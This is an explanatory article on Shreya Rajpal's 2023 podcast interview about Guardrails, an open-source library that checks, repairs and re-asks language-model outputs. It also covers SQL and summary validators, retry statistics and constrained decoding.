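# Shreya Rajpal's 2023 Latent Space interview on checking the outputs of language models

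## The interview and the problem it addressed

Guardrails is an open-source Python library that checks a language model's output before other software uses it. Shreya Rajpal, a machine-learning engineer, released it in early 2023. The Latent Space podcast published an interview with Rajpal, *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM outputs*, on 15 May that year. In the interview, which runs just over an hour, Rajpal argued that developers should write down what a correct output looks like, check every output against that description in code, and repair or retry any that fail.

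The hosts were swyx, the podcast's writer and editor, and Alessio Fanelli, a partner at the investment firm Decibel Partners. They explain little of the background because their audience is engineers who build products on AI models. Roughly the first forty minutes are about Rajpal's library. They discuss why she chose a markup language for describing outputs, how the library checks database queries, how it might work with AI agents (systems in which a model chooses and carries out a series of steps), and whether anyone can promise a level of service when a model's output varies. The rest covers running an open-source project and Rajpal's time at Apple under the researcher Ian Goodfellow, and includes a round of quick questions.

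### What a model returns and what a program needs

A language model (LLM) takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it reaches a stopping point. The text the developer supplies at the start is called the prompt. Parnin, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Building Your Own Product Copilot*, suggest thinking of these models as engines for completing documents. Even when a developer wants a number, a table or a database query, the model always returns a string of text that plausibly continues the prompt. Because each token is drawn at random according to its probability, the same prompt can produce a different string the next time. Slightly rewording the prompt can also change the answer. *How to Ask the AI* (2026) still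 treats both as common experiences.

People can usually cope with wrong output from a language model. In *Trust, but Verify*, a conference talk from later that year, Rajpal (2023) gave the example of GitHub Copilot, which proposes code while a programmer types. The programmer ignores a proposal that is wrong. In most software, nobody reviews the output before the program uses it. A billing program needs the amount in a known place and form, so developers commonly ask the model for JSON, a text format that sets out values under named fields. The models of early 2023 often added conversational text around the JSON. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Keeping the AI Revolution on the Rails*, a second podcast interview from the same month, Rajpal recalled outputs that opened with an announcement of the answer and closed with a hope that it had helped. A human reader can skip that text, but a parser,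 the code that splits text into fields, fails on the first word of it.

In the interview, Rajpal contrasted language models with databases. A database query for what one customer spent last month returns the same correct figure every time, as long as the records stay the same. This reliability lets engineers build one component on top of another. If each component instead gives a usable answer 95% of the time, and failures are independent, a chain of five runs without an error only about 77% of the time.

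### How little the developer controlled

Rajpal ran into the problem in late 2022, while building applications that answered questions about private documents. The applications sometimes worked well but often worked badly. Rajpal told Latent Space that the prompt was the only tool available, and that developers could achieve only so much by putting instructions in capital letters, adding exclamation marks and telling the model to follow them.

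According to *Shreya Rajpal*, a speaker biography from Stanford Law School, Rajpal developed computer-vision models for the perception systems of self-driving cars at Drive.ai, worked on machine learning in Apple's Special Projects Group, and then joined Predibase, a machine-learning infrastructure company, as founding engineer. In jobs like these the team owns the model, and the usual remedy when it misreads some kind of input is to collect more examples of that input and retrain it. A developer who calls another company's model over the internet can do neither, and Rajpal said in The Cognitive Revolution that this was what separated the new work from the old. By May Rajpal had left Predibase to work on Guardrails full time.

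Rajpal overstated the case slightly when she called the prompt the "only knob" there. Developers could also set the maximum length of the answer and the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours the most likely tokens. Some could fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, had done this with the older GPT-3 to write video scripts at the company Waymark. But changing the temperature can't guarantee that a field will hold a number, and fine-tuning makes the desired output more likely without ruling out others. Rajpal also considered fine-tuning slow and expensive, even though her job at Predibase had been to make training easier.

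Developers also did not decide when the model changed. Rajpal had written prompts that worked until an update to the underlying model broke them. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) explains that an application that asked for "gpt-4" would move to a new version automatically, while one that asked for a dated version would keep the old behaviour until OpenAI withdrew it. Developers could therefore postpone rewriting their prompts by choosing a dated version. OpenAI acknowledged that a new version could do worse on some tasks even when most of its measurements had improved.

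The same announcement, dated 13 June 2023, introduced function calling. Developers could now describe the fields they wanted in JSON Schema, a standard notation, and OpenAI had trained the new models to answer in JSON that fitted the description. OpenAI claimed only that this would return structured data "more reliably", not that it always would. Rajpal's interview came four weeks earlier, when OpenAI's customers had no such feature and had to request the format in English.

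This account comes from Rajpal alone, and she was promoting a tool. Parnin and colleagues, researchers at Microsoft and GitHub, provide better evidence that the difficulty was general. They interviewed 26 software engineers building products on language models and screened out people with extensive machine-learning experience, so the group was closer to ordinary developers than Rajpal was. One engineer described giving the model a schema of permitted responses, only for it to invent objects that did not conform. Another called the models "very, very fragile". The study contains no failure rates, so it shows that the problem was familiar but not how often it occurred.

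One team in that study solved the problem in a way that conflicts with Rajpal's approach. The engineers wanted a list of objects representing a project's files and folders, but the model tended to draw a folder tree in plain characters. After much effort, they gave up on the list and shipped a product that reads the drawing, because they had concluded that pushing a model away from the format it tends to produce raises the error rate. This is sensible when that format contains everything the program needs, but it helps little when the next component is a payment system with its own fixed requirements.

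### A specification and code that enforces it

Rajpal described Guardrails to Latent Space as having two parts, a specification and code that enforces it. In the specification, the developer states what the output should look like. It can cover only structure and types, such as an object with two text fields, or also what Rajpal called semantic correctness, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source documents. In May 2023 users wrote the specification in RAIL (Reliable AI Markup Language), a dialect of XML. The code first adds the requirements to the prompt to improve the odds of a good answer, then checks the output. If something fails, the code takes the action the developer has chosen, such as re-asking, which means sending the failed output back to the model with the reason for the failure.

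Guardrails AI, the company built around the library, gave an example in the package description it published with an early version. A developer wants a tweet-length explanation of a bank run and a web address for further reading. The specification calls for an object with those two fields. The explanation must have between 200 and 280 characters, and the address must be reachable. The library prompts the model again if the length is wrong, and removes the address from the result if it does not respond. In the published run, the model returned an explanation of a little over 200 characters and a link to the financial reference site Investopedia.

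A developer can ask for 200 to 280 characters in a prompt, even in capital letters, but the model may not comply. The library counts the characters in the output, so the check does not depend on the model following the instruction. Rajpal drew the idea partly from self-driving cars, where fixed rules act on the output of a learned vision system.

Other developers were trying the same remedy. *A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (2024) traces how LangChain, a widely used framework for building applications on language models, first gained parsers for a few output formats and later gained others that retried or repaired outputs the first ones could not read. Even with these parsers and careful prompts, a structured output was likely but not guaranteed. Rajpal's approach was more general because it let developers attach any test to any field and specify separately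 what to do if that test failed.

This approach requires the developer to know in advance what a good answer looks like and to be able to express it as a test. That seems reasonable for many business applications, and it may even save work. In *We Need Structured Output*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded from a survey that constraints on the output could streamline the repetitive work of writing and testing prompts. The requirement is much harder to meet for open-ended writing. Rajpal told Latent Space that it would be difficult to automate a rule that marketing copy be witty.

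The library was at a very early stage. Its package description included a warning that it was "an alpha release, so expect sharp edges and bugs", and Guardrails AI (2023) did not announce version 0.2.0 until 7 September. Fanelli had seen from the list of contributors that Rajpal had written by far the most code, with Rajpal's husband second and everyone else a long way behind. Labenz counted about 1,200 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, where users star projects that interest them. The documentation listed around twenty ready-made checks. Rajpal had released the one for SQL, the standard language for database queries, two days before the recording, and several for summaries that same morning. Rajpal said some users had already put the SQL check into products they were building, but it was too new to have a track record. The interview contains no measurement of how much the library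 improved anyone's results, so the proposal has to be judged by its reasoning and by what other people have found since.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

The word "guarantee" recurs throughout the interview, and the package description offers "structure, type and quality guarantees". "Guarantee" can mean at least three things, and the case for Guardrails is much stronger under some meanings than others.

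The weakest sense concerns form. The output is valid JSON, has the required fields, and has numbers in the fields meant for them. A text either parses or doesn't, so ordinary code can check this completely.

A guarantee can also mean that the output has passed a stated check, such as whether the explanation has the right length, the address responds or the query runs. The value of that guarantee depends on the check. A character count is reliable, but some checks use a model themselves. When Labenz pressed the point, Rajpal agreed that asking GPT-4 whether an output is correct is a form of validation that is "not deterministic at all". Rajpal used "deterministic" for both fixed rules and small models whose randomness the developer can control, so passing a check can mean only that a second model agreed with the first.

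Most users would like the word to mean that the output is true and useful. The checks in the bank-run example can't establish that, even together, because an explanation of 207 characters can be mistaken and a reachable page can be about something else. Rajpal accepted this limit, telling The Cognitive Revolution that in some high-stakes fields a human has to confirm the answer.

Any guarantee about an output, even about its form, depends on what the library does when a check fails. Rajpal told Labenz that by default Guardrails ran the checks, logged any failures and returned the output unchanged. Developers who kept the default got a useful record of failures but no protection from them. A stricter setting could withhold a bad output, but it could not make the model produce a good one. Under that setting, Guardrails could guarantee only that any output it returned had passed the checks.

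Language models still get the format of an output right far more often than its content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving each a source text, a question and a JSON schema, then comparing every value in the answer with a verified one. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, met the schema in 99.3% of its responses but got every field right in 46.9%. The highest share of individual values that any model got right was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

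These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. The scoring requires an exact match, so "United States" scores zero where the verified answer is "American", and a correct list in a different order loses marks. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Their employer, JigsawStack, has a model in the ranking, though not at the top. But no schema can catch the errors that remain. In one case the source described a person as a "country music artist" and composer, and the model returned "American country music artist", adding a nationality that was not in the source. The JSON was still valid and the value was text, as the schema required.

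## Extracting fees from a credit card agreement: RAIL and re-asking

Rajpal's favourite test case while she was prototyping Guardrails was her own credit card agreement with Chase. She wanted to extract its key terms as JSON and pass them to another system. About a week after the Latent Space recording, she described a correct result to The Cognitive Revolution. An interest rate had to be a number within a reasonable range. The name of a fee had to be concise, because an application would display it. Each rate also needed a relevant description of suitable length.

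### From specification to checked output

A specification for a very similar task appears in Guardrails AI's *Use Guardrails via RAIL*. Cut down to two fields and one check, it looks like this:

```xml
<output>
  <list name="fees">
    <object>
      <string name="name" format="two-words"
              on-fail-two-words="reask"/>
      <float name="value"/>
    </object>
  </list>
</output>
```

The tags specify a list of objects, each with a piece of text called "name" and a decimal number called "value". The `format` attribute attaches a check to the name, and the `on-fail-two-words` attribute sets the corrective action if the name fails that check. A complete specification also contains a prompt with slots for the document and the schema.

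When the program runs, the library first compiles the schema into the prompt, mostly by copying the XML without the on-fail attributes. It adds a stock sentence introducing the XML as a description of the information to extract, and a stock instruction to return only a valid JSON object, with null wherever the model is unsure. The library then calls the model, parses the reply as JSON and runs the checks on each field.

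Suppose the model returns "annual membership fee" as a name. This fails the two-words check, whose action is `reask`, so the library sends the model a new prompt with an error message explaining what was wrong. The library parses and checks the new answer in the same way, and repeats the process until everything passes or it reaches the retry limit, which the developer sets with the `num_reasks` argument.

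Re-asking is one of seven corrective actions in Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*. Applied to this fee name, they work as follows:

| Action | Result for "annual membership fee" |
|---|---|
| `reask` | The model receives the error message and produces a new answer |
| `fix` | Code repairs the value, here by keeping the first two words |
| `filter` | The library drops the name and returns the other fields |
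| `refrain` | The library returns nothing |
| `noop` | The library returns the name unchanged and logs the failure |
| `exception` | The library raises an error |
| `fix_reask` | Code repairs the value and checks it again, and the library re-asks only if the repair fails |

Rajpal recommended using code to fix easy errors because it is cheaper and faster than calling the model again. According to the documentation, if a specification contains a check that the library doesn't support, the library by default skips it without raising an error but still includes its name in the prompt. A developer who misspells "two-words" could therefore believe that a check is running when it isn't. Setting `strict` to true on the output element makes the library raise an error instead.

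### Why Rajpal chose XML

Fanelli asked Rajpal why she had used XML rather than YAML or JSON, and she said people asked her about XML more than anything else. She had started with Python classes but found them too verbose for just describing the shape of the output. She had also tried TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, but ended up packing information about a field into its name.

XML separates the properties of a field from the fields inside it. A fee's description, checks and corrective actions are attributes of its tag, while its name and value are child elements. JSON and YAML have no built-in way to do this, so a specification written in them needs a convention to distinguish a property called "description" from a field called "description". Rajpal found that the descriptions also improved the outputs, because each one acted as a small prompt.

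She borrowed other parts of the design from web pages. In HTML, a button can have an event handler, which is code that runs when someone clicks it. The on-fail attributes similarly specify what happens when a check fails. Attaching checks through `format` resembles using the `style` attribute to add CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, to a single element.

Rajpal also wanted people who don't write code to be able to use RAIL, and she had tried it on non-engineer friends. This surprised swyx, who also asked about SQL and LMQL, a query language for language models with SQL-like syntax. Rajpal thought a new dialect of SQL would take more effort to learn than markup. While agreeing with her choice, swyx said there was a case for LMQL because business analysts already know SQL. Rajpal replied that large companies are also comfortable with XML.

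Less than four months later, Guardrails AI returned to Python classes with version 0.2, which added native support for Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against a class with typed fields. Developers could now create a guard directly from such a class. Earlier versions had supported Pydantic only through a special decorator, according to the Guardrails AI migration guide. Version 0.2 also removed the `<script>` tag, which had let users embed code in a RAIL file. In May, Rajpal had promised a code-first version for people who hated XML.

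With Pydantic, a field in a class can still carry its own description and checks, which was the most important part of the design. Pydantic also suited programmers who already wrote their data models in Python. RAIL remained available, but later projects often use the same re-asking loop without it. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that extracts solar-cell data from papers and retries up to three times, adding the Pydantic error to the request.

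### Outputs that pass and are still wrong

The documented repair for the two-words check turns "annual membership fee" into "annual membership", which most readers would still understand. But a card agreement may list both a cash advance fee and a cash advance rate, and the same repair shortens both to "cash advance". Both pass the check, even though an application can no longer tell them apart.

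A wrong number can pass even more easily. Suppose the developer allows interest rates from 0% to 40%, and the agreement sets a rate of 21% for purchases and 29% for cash advances. If the model puts 29 in the field for purchases, the value is still a number in the allowed range, so it passes the check and the library does not re-ask.

Stricter checks can catch some of these errors. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) describes three levels of validation: whether the output has the right syntax, whether its values appear in the source text, and whether its fields agree arithmetically, such as whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total. Checking the source text would catch an invented rate but not this error, because 29% appears in the agreement. An arithmetic check wouldn't catch it either, because the two rates don't have to add up to a particular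 total.

Looking for a value in the source is still useful. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) examined fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from CORD, a difficult collection. Only 49.0% of the values were correct, but values with support in the source were correct about 35 percentage points more often than the rest.

*ExtractBench* (2026) is probably the closest published test to Rajpal's case. It includes credit agreements with a schema of 13 fields. These were the easiest documents in the benchmark, yet models that could read them got 56.3% of the fields right. Across all document types, 72.9% of fields were correct when the output was valid JSON.

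### How much retrying helps

If each attempt fails its checks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is *p*ⁿ. With a failure rate of 20%, three attempts leave 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8% of inputs, without a valid answer.

That result changes if some inputs always fail. Suppose 10% of inputs fail every time and each of the others fails one attempt in nine. The failure rate on the first attempt is still 20%, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. But after three attempts, about 10.1% of inputs still have no valid answer, because 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101. A developer who measures only first attempts can't tell whether some inputs always fail.

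Data on code repair show both effects. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models short Python problems and returned any error message for up to four more attempts. On one set of 257 problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 36.2% on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, 13.1% would remain unsolved after the second, and 13.2% did. After five attempts, 6.2% remained unsolved, ten times the share expected if attempts were independent. The first retry probably fixed mistakes the model could easily avoid, while later retries were mostly on problems it could not solve.

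*DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of re-asking, seven months after Rajpal's interview. It added checks and re-asking to DSPy, a framework for building programs from calls to language models, and tested them with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. On a test set of 500 examples, the share of quiz questions in correct JSON rose from 37.6% to 98.8%, and the share valid overall from 30.5% to 70.5%. The baseline prompt already contained the requirements, so stating them does not explain the gain.

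The same method worked less well for writing tweets. The share of tweets that met the no-hashtag requirement rose from 19.8% to 67.6%, but overall quality barely changed, and the share faithful to the sources fell from 79.0% to 70.4%. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that repairs for one requirement can undo repairs for another. Their main comparison was with a single attempt, so it can't separate the benefit of the error message from that of trying again.

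More recent models still need retries when the schema appears only in the prompt. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on a three-step question-answering task with a Pydantic schema for each step. About 76% of first attempts passed. With up to three retries per step, each including the validation error, 948 of 973 runs finished.

Of the 25 runs that did not finish, 24 used Claude Haiku 4.5. All 475 of that model's first attempts failed because it wrapped its JSON in code block markers. Retrying fixed 451 of them. In the other 24, the model exceeded the length limit on the same field at every attempt. The markers hid this problem because the parser reported only invalid JSON. In 23 of these cases, the model received the length error just once before its retries ran out. Verma suggests removing the markers before composing the error message,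 but did not test whether this would help.

Some retries may be unnecessary because the limit is too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 18 times by exceeding length limits, usually by a small margin. When Verma checked the same outputs against looser limits, all 18 passed. The two-word limit on fee names is worth checking in the same way, especially if an application has room for three words.

An alternative to re-asking is to discard the failed answer and start again. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, compared the two in theorem proving, where a program can check every proof. They took 167 difficult problems, each with a failed proof, and gave the model Qwen3.6-27B four fresh tries at each under several conditions. It solved 45 when the prompt only asked for a correct proof, but 18 when the prompt also included a notice of failure and the failed proof. Adding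 the checker's error message raised this to 40. The error message therefore helped mainly by offsetting the harm of showing the failed proof, which the model often copied. A specialised prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved only 12 of 137 problems with the failed proof and error message, compared with 34 without them.

Results differ on other tasks. When Arimbur compared five rounds of repair with five independent samples, repair scored higher with Llama 3.3 70B, 93.3% to 90.9%, and used less than half as many tokens. Independent samples scored higher with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is imperfect because the independent samples used a higher temperature. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), where a model writes lists of rules for a system to follow, feedback outperformed independent restarts by about 14 percentage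 points on one group of tests. None of these tasks is document extraction, so a developer would have to compare the two strategies on the actual documents.

The content of the error message can matter more than the number of retries. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had models plan moves in 50 small text-based games, with up to four calls per game. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 14 games when it received only the original error, 18 when the message also gave the bad command and its position, and 36 when the message listed valid alternatives as well. It solved 35 when the same information was written in ordinary prose. On a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight did not increase the number solved with the original error alone.

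This suggests that re-asking should work well for fields in a credit card agreement that have a short list of allowed values, such as the type of fee, because the validator can include the list in its message. When a validator rejects an interest rate of 210%, its message can include the allowed range but not the correct rate.

### The prompt "contract"

Rajpal told Latent Space that the library's users have a "contract" with her, and that she does the prompt engineering needed to get well-structured output from the model. If a model update breaks the prompts, she fixes them.

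Verma's results show how hard this contract would be to keep. The prompts in that study also asked for JSON only. Haiku 4.5 failed to follow this instruction on every first attempt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never added a wrapper in 502 attempts. In a small follow-up on one set of questions, Haiku 4.5 failed 64.9% of attempts with the original prompt, 52.4% with a more forceful instruction and 50.0% with worked examples. The groups were not matched, so the differences are only suggestive, but none of the prompts came close to solving the problem. Guardrails accepts any model that takes text and returns text, so its maintainers would have to find wording that works for models they have never tested.

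Until version 0.6, the Guardrails library sometimes added schema instructions to a prompt automatically. Guardrails AI later stopped doing this because changing developers' prompts without being asked had caused "confusion and unexpected behavior". The standard wording is still available, but developers must now insert it themselves.

Version 0.6 also changed what the library does by default when a check fails. It used to log the failure and carry on, so new users could not tell whether their checks were working. It now raises an error, which is safer for a program that stores interest rates, although developers have to write code to handle the error.

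### Constrained decoding

Re-asking deals with a badly formed output after the model has written it. Constrained decoding prevents many such outputs by controlling which tokens the model can choose. JSON Schema (2025) published an explanation by .txt, which builds one of these systems. The software works out which outputs the schema allows, then removes any token that would break the schema before the model draws each new one. After `"value":` in the fee example, the model could begin a number but not text.

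Constrained decoding took over much of the structural work that Guardrails did in 2023. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, January 2025) describes it as the dominant technology for enforcing structured output. The paper tests six systems, including open tools such as Outlines and XGrammar and the services of OpenAI and Google's Gemini, on about 10,000 real schemas. Verma cites its finding that support for schema features varied substantially. Rules that depend on other parts of the output, such as a requirement that every item in a list be different, are particularly difficult to enforce.

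Constrained decoding can guarantee that an answer fits a schema if the system supports every rule in the schema and the model finishes its answer. It can't run arbitrary code on the finished answer, such as a Pydantic check that two fields agree, so Verma expects developers to keep validating and retrying even when they use it. It also can't determine which of two interest rates applies to purchases.

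Singh and colleagues measured the effect on three models using 115 meeting transcripts. They compared putting the schema only in the prompt with also sending it to the provider for enforcement:

| Model | Valid against schema, prompt only | Valid against schema, enforced | Correct values, prompt only | Correct values, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
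| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Enforcement did not always produce valid output, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with it. One possible cause is the benchmark's limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, since an object that is cut off can't be valid.

The small gains in correct values seem to come almost entirely from more valid outputs, meaning ones a program can read. Values in an invalid answer score zero on the benchmark, so dividing the share of correct values by the share of valid outputs gives a rough accuracy for valid answers alone. Enforcing the schema changed this accuracy from about 27.6% to 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from about 24.6% to 24.4% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, so the values in valid answers were about as likely to be wrong as before.

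## Checking SQL queries and written text: how validators work

The validator Rajpal described in most detail to Latent Space, "bug-free SQL", is for applications that turn questions in ordinary English into SQL. It checks whether the model's output is a working database query. A JSON schema can require a field to contain text, but it can't check whether that text is a working query.

### Running the query in a sandbox

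The developer gives the validator either a connection to a database or a file with the database's schema, meaning its tables and columns. The validator builds a sandbox, a separate database where a bad query can do no harm, once at startup so that the application doesn't have to build one for every query. It then uses the sandbox to run every query the model writes. If the database raises an error, the validator packages the error message, and the library can send it back to the model through the re-asking loop.

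Suppose a table called `employees` has the columns `name` and `salary`, and the model writes `SELECT nme FROM employees`. The grammar is fine, so a syntax check would accept the query. The sandbox rejects it because there is no column called `nme`. This impressed swyx, who had expected the validator to check only syntax.

Rajpal's SQL tool also added a description of the tables to the prompt. It then searched earlier requests for the ones most similar to the user's question and included them as examples.

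What the validator checks depends on how the developer sets it up. According to Guardrails AI's *Valid SQL*, the current version checks only syntax if it has neither a database connection nor a schema. The sample code there supplies neither, so `SELECT * FROM EMPLOYEES;` passes whether or not an `EMPLOYEES` table exists, while `SELEKT ID FROM USERS;` fails.

If the validator is given a database connection, it runs the query on that database. If that is the company's live database, a generated delete command could erase real records during the check. If the validator is given a schema file instead, it avoids this risk by creating a local copy of the database. But that copy has no rows, so testing on it can't reveal errors that depend on the data, or queries that would take an hour on the real tables.

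Other validators limit what a query may do. One rejects queries that contain operations the developer has forbidden. Its description on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, presents it as protection against SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a query. Rajpal described another check, which looks for columns with private data, and said the same could be done for whole tables. Both checks are quick because they only inspect the query.

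A search for forbidden names would miss `SELECT * FROM employees`, which returns every column, including salary, without naming any of them. It is safer to give the application a database account that can't read the private columns, and to use the validator to produce a helpful error message.

### Repairing small errors in code

The hosts objected that all this is slow. Rajpal's answer was to use code to repair simple errors and re-ask the model only when that fails. If a query contains a misspelt table name, code can compare the name with the real ones in the database and substitute the nearest match. She called this the more classical way of doing machine learning.

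A common way to find the nearest name is to count the single-character changes needed to turn the model's table name into each real one. `employes` is one change from `employees`, and if no other table is close, the repair is almost certainly right. The method is riskier when table names resemble each other. If a database has `orders_2023` and `orders_2025`, and the model writes `orders_2024`, both real names are one change away. Picking either gives a query that runs but returns sales for the wrong year. Without the repair, the database would have raised a visible error. Code should therefore make the substitution only when one name is much closer than the others.

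Guardrails AI has since become more cautious about automatic correction. Its *Error and Remediation* describes repairs and re-asking as useful for simple cases, but recommends raising an error as an application gets more complex. The application can then respond differently depending on which check failed. For example, it might send a misspelt table name back to the model but end the conversation after a request for private data.

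### Logs

Each time the library ran, it recorded the prompt, the model's raw output, the checks, their results and any corrective action. Rajpal had designed the display for her own work in notebooks, documents that mix code with its results, and swyx said he had never seen anything like it in machine-learning tools. He also pointed out that monitoring software such as Datadog couldn't read it. Rajpal left that problem for later.

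The library now keeps the same information as structured data. Guardrails AI's *Logs and History* gives the example of a model that chooses a weapon in a fantasy game and picks a spoon, which isn't on the list of allowed weapons. The log stores the validator's name, the rejected value, its place in the output and an error message listing the four valid choices. It keeps a separate entry for each retry. Grafana's *Guardrails AI*, a monitoring dashboard, uses such records to chart validation errors and let developers trace them to particular requests.

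Logs are also the natural place to look for validator mistakes. A log doesn't record whether a rejection was justified, but a developer can grade a sample of accepted and rejected outputs by hand. Grading only the rejected ones would miss every bad output the validators accepted.

### Queries that run and are still wrong

Guardrails AI's *Natural Language to Bug Free SQL* asks a model for the name of the employee with the highest salary. The model, GPT-4o mini, returns this query, which passes:

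```sql
SELECT name FROM employees ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 1;
```

The prompt contains no schema, so the model guessed the table and column names. Even if the guesses are right, the query returns only one person when two share the top salary. In PostgreSQL, a database system, a descending sort also puts missing values first by default, so if one employee has no recorded salary, the query returns that person as the best paid. "Bug-free" here means only that the query has no syntax errors.

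Text-to-SQL benchmarks test for this by running the model's query and a reference query on the same data and comparing the results. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) introduced BIRD, one of the best known, in *Can LLM Already Serve as a Database Interface?* It has 12,751 pairs of questions and queries across 95 databases. GPT-4 got the right result for 54.9% of the test questions, compared with 93.0% for people. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2024) made a harder benchmark, *Spider 2.0*, from real business databases, which often have more than 1,000 columns. Their agent, using OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 21.3% of the Spider 2.0 tasks, compared with a score of 73.0% on BIRD.

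These results are too old to indicate how often current models fail. They also don't separate queries that crash from queries that return the wrong rows, so they don't measure how many errors a sandbox would miss. The method is still useful before launch, when a developer can write reference queries for a few dozen typical questions and compare their results with those of the model's queries. After launch, there is no reference query for a new question, so the validator can check only that the model's query runs and obeys the rules.

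### Checking a summary

With text, even people may disagree about what is correct. Each of Rajpal's validators for summaries tests something narrower than whether the summary is good.

One compares the summary with its source sentence by sentence. A common way to do this is with an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

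cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. For each summary sentence, the validator finds the source sentence with the highest similarity score. If that score is below a threshold the developer sets, the validator rejects the summary sentence.

A higher threshold catches more invented sentences but also rejects more accurate paraphrases. Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem that similar sentences can contradict each other. "The annual fee rose by $20" and "The annual fee fell by $20" differ by only one word, so they are likely to score as very similar. A different validator on PyPI uses natural language inference, where a model judges whether one text follows from another. This is closer to what readers mean by a faithful summary, but the validator is only as good as the model's judgement.

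Other checks are simpler. The redundancy check uses fuzzy matching to find sentences with nearly the same wording, so it can miss a point repeated in different words. The reading-time check sets a maximum, such as two minutes, which allows 400 words at 200 words a minute. A summary can pass all of these checks and still leave out the document's most important point. PyPI now also lists a validator that checks whether the summary covers the topics in the source.

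### Promising a level of service

A service-level agreement (SLA) is a promise that a service will meet a measurable standard, such as 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Rajpal had described Guardrails as providing SLAs for model outputs, and Fanelli asked how that could work for a marketing article.

Rajpal suggested splitting the article into parts, such as a title, a short summary and a longer description of the product, and listing the points it must cover. The developer can then set a length or reading level for each part. She argued that developers can enforce anything that code or a model can check, which leaves out qualities such as wit.

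She limited the promise to content, because the library can't control how long another company's model takes to respond. But checking content also adds to the response time, because every retry requires another call and some validators run their own models. Guardrails AI's *Remote Validation Inference* explains that some of these models take milliseconds on a graphics processor but tens of seconds on an ordinary processor. If a developer enforces a strict standard for content, some customers will wait longer for an answer and others may not get one. A useful SLA would therefore also state how many requests receive an answer and how quickly.

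The right standard also depends on the application. Rajpal had spoken to someone building a tool for content creators, who wanted writing that sounded authentic. The caution built into existing models made their text too clean. Rajpal suggested that the developer could write a validator requiring some profanity, the reverse of the profanity check already in the library.

This shows that the framework is flexible, but also that a measurable rule can replace the real goal. A model told that its text failed for lack of profanity can add a swear word without making the text more authentic. Splitting marketing copy into parts carries the same risk, because the copy can be dull even if every part is the right length.

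### What an imperfect validator lets through

Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. A validator rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 760 | 20 | 780 |
| Rejected | 40 | 180 | 220 |

Of the 780 accepted summaries, 20 are wrong, or about 2.6%, down from 20%. The 90% figure is the share of wrong outputs that the validator rejects, not the share of accepted outputs that are right, and it doesn't guarantee that any one summary is correct.

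The error rate among accepted summaries also depends on how accurate the model is. If only half of its summaries are right, the same validator accepts 475 right ones and 50 wrong ones, so about 9.5% of accepted summaries are wrong. A developer who tests a validator on easy documents and then uses it on difficult ones will get more errors than expected.

Retrying can increase the share of accepted summaries that are wrong. Suppose the 200 wrong summaries come from documents the model always gets wrong, and the validator has an independent 10% chance of missing the error on each attempt. With up to three attempts, a wrong summary has a 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, chance of being accepted. The validator then accepts about 54 wrong summaries and nearly all 800 right ones, so the share of accepted summaries that are wrong rises from 2.6% to about 6.3%. If the validator instead catches the same error every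 time, retries don't let more wrong summaries through. The developer needs to know which is the case before raising the retry limit.

### How well validators agree with people

Figures like the 90% and 5% in this example usually come from comparing the validator's decisions with people's. This comparison assumes that people know what they want. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built a tool that proposes criteria and several ways to check each one, with either code or a model. A person grades some outputs, and the tool selects the checks that best match those grades.

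When nine practitioners used it, they needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to revise those criteria. The researchers called this "criteria drift". The study was small and qualitative, so it can't establish how common the problem is, but it is a difficulty for an approach that starts from a written specification. For text, the first specification is probably best treated as a draft to revise after reading real outputs. Early human grades may also need redoing, because the graders might now decide differently.

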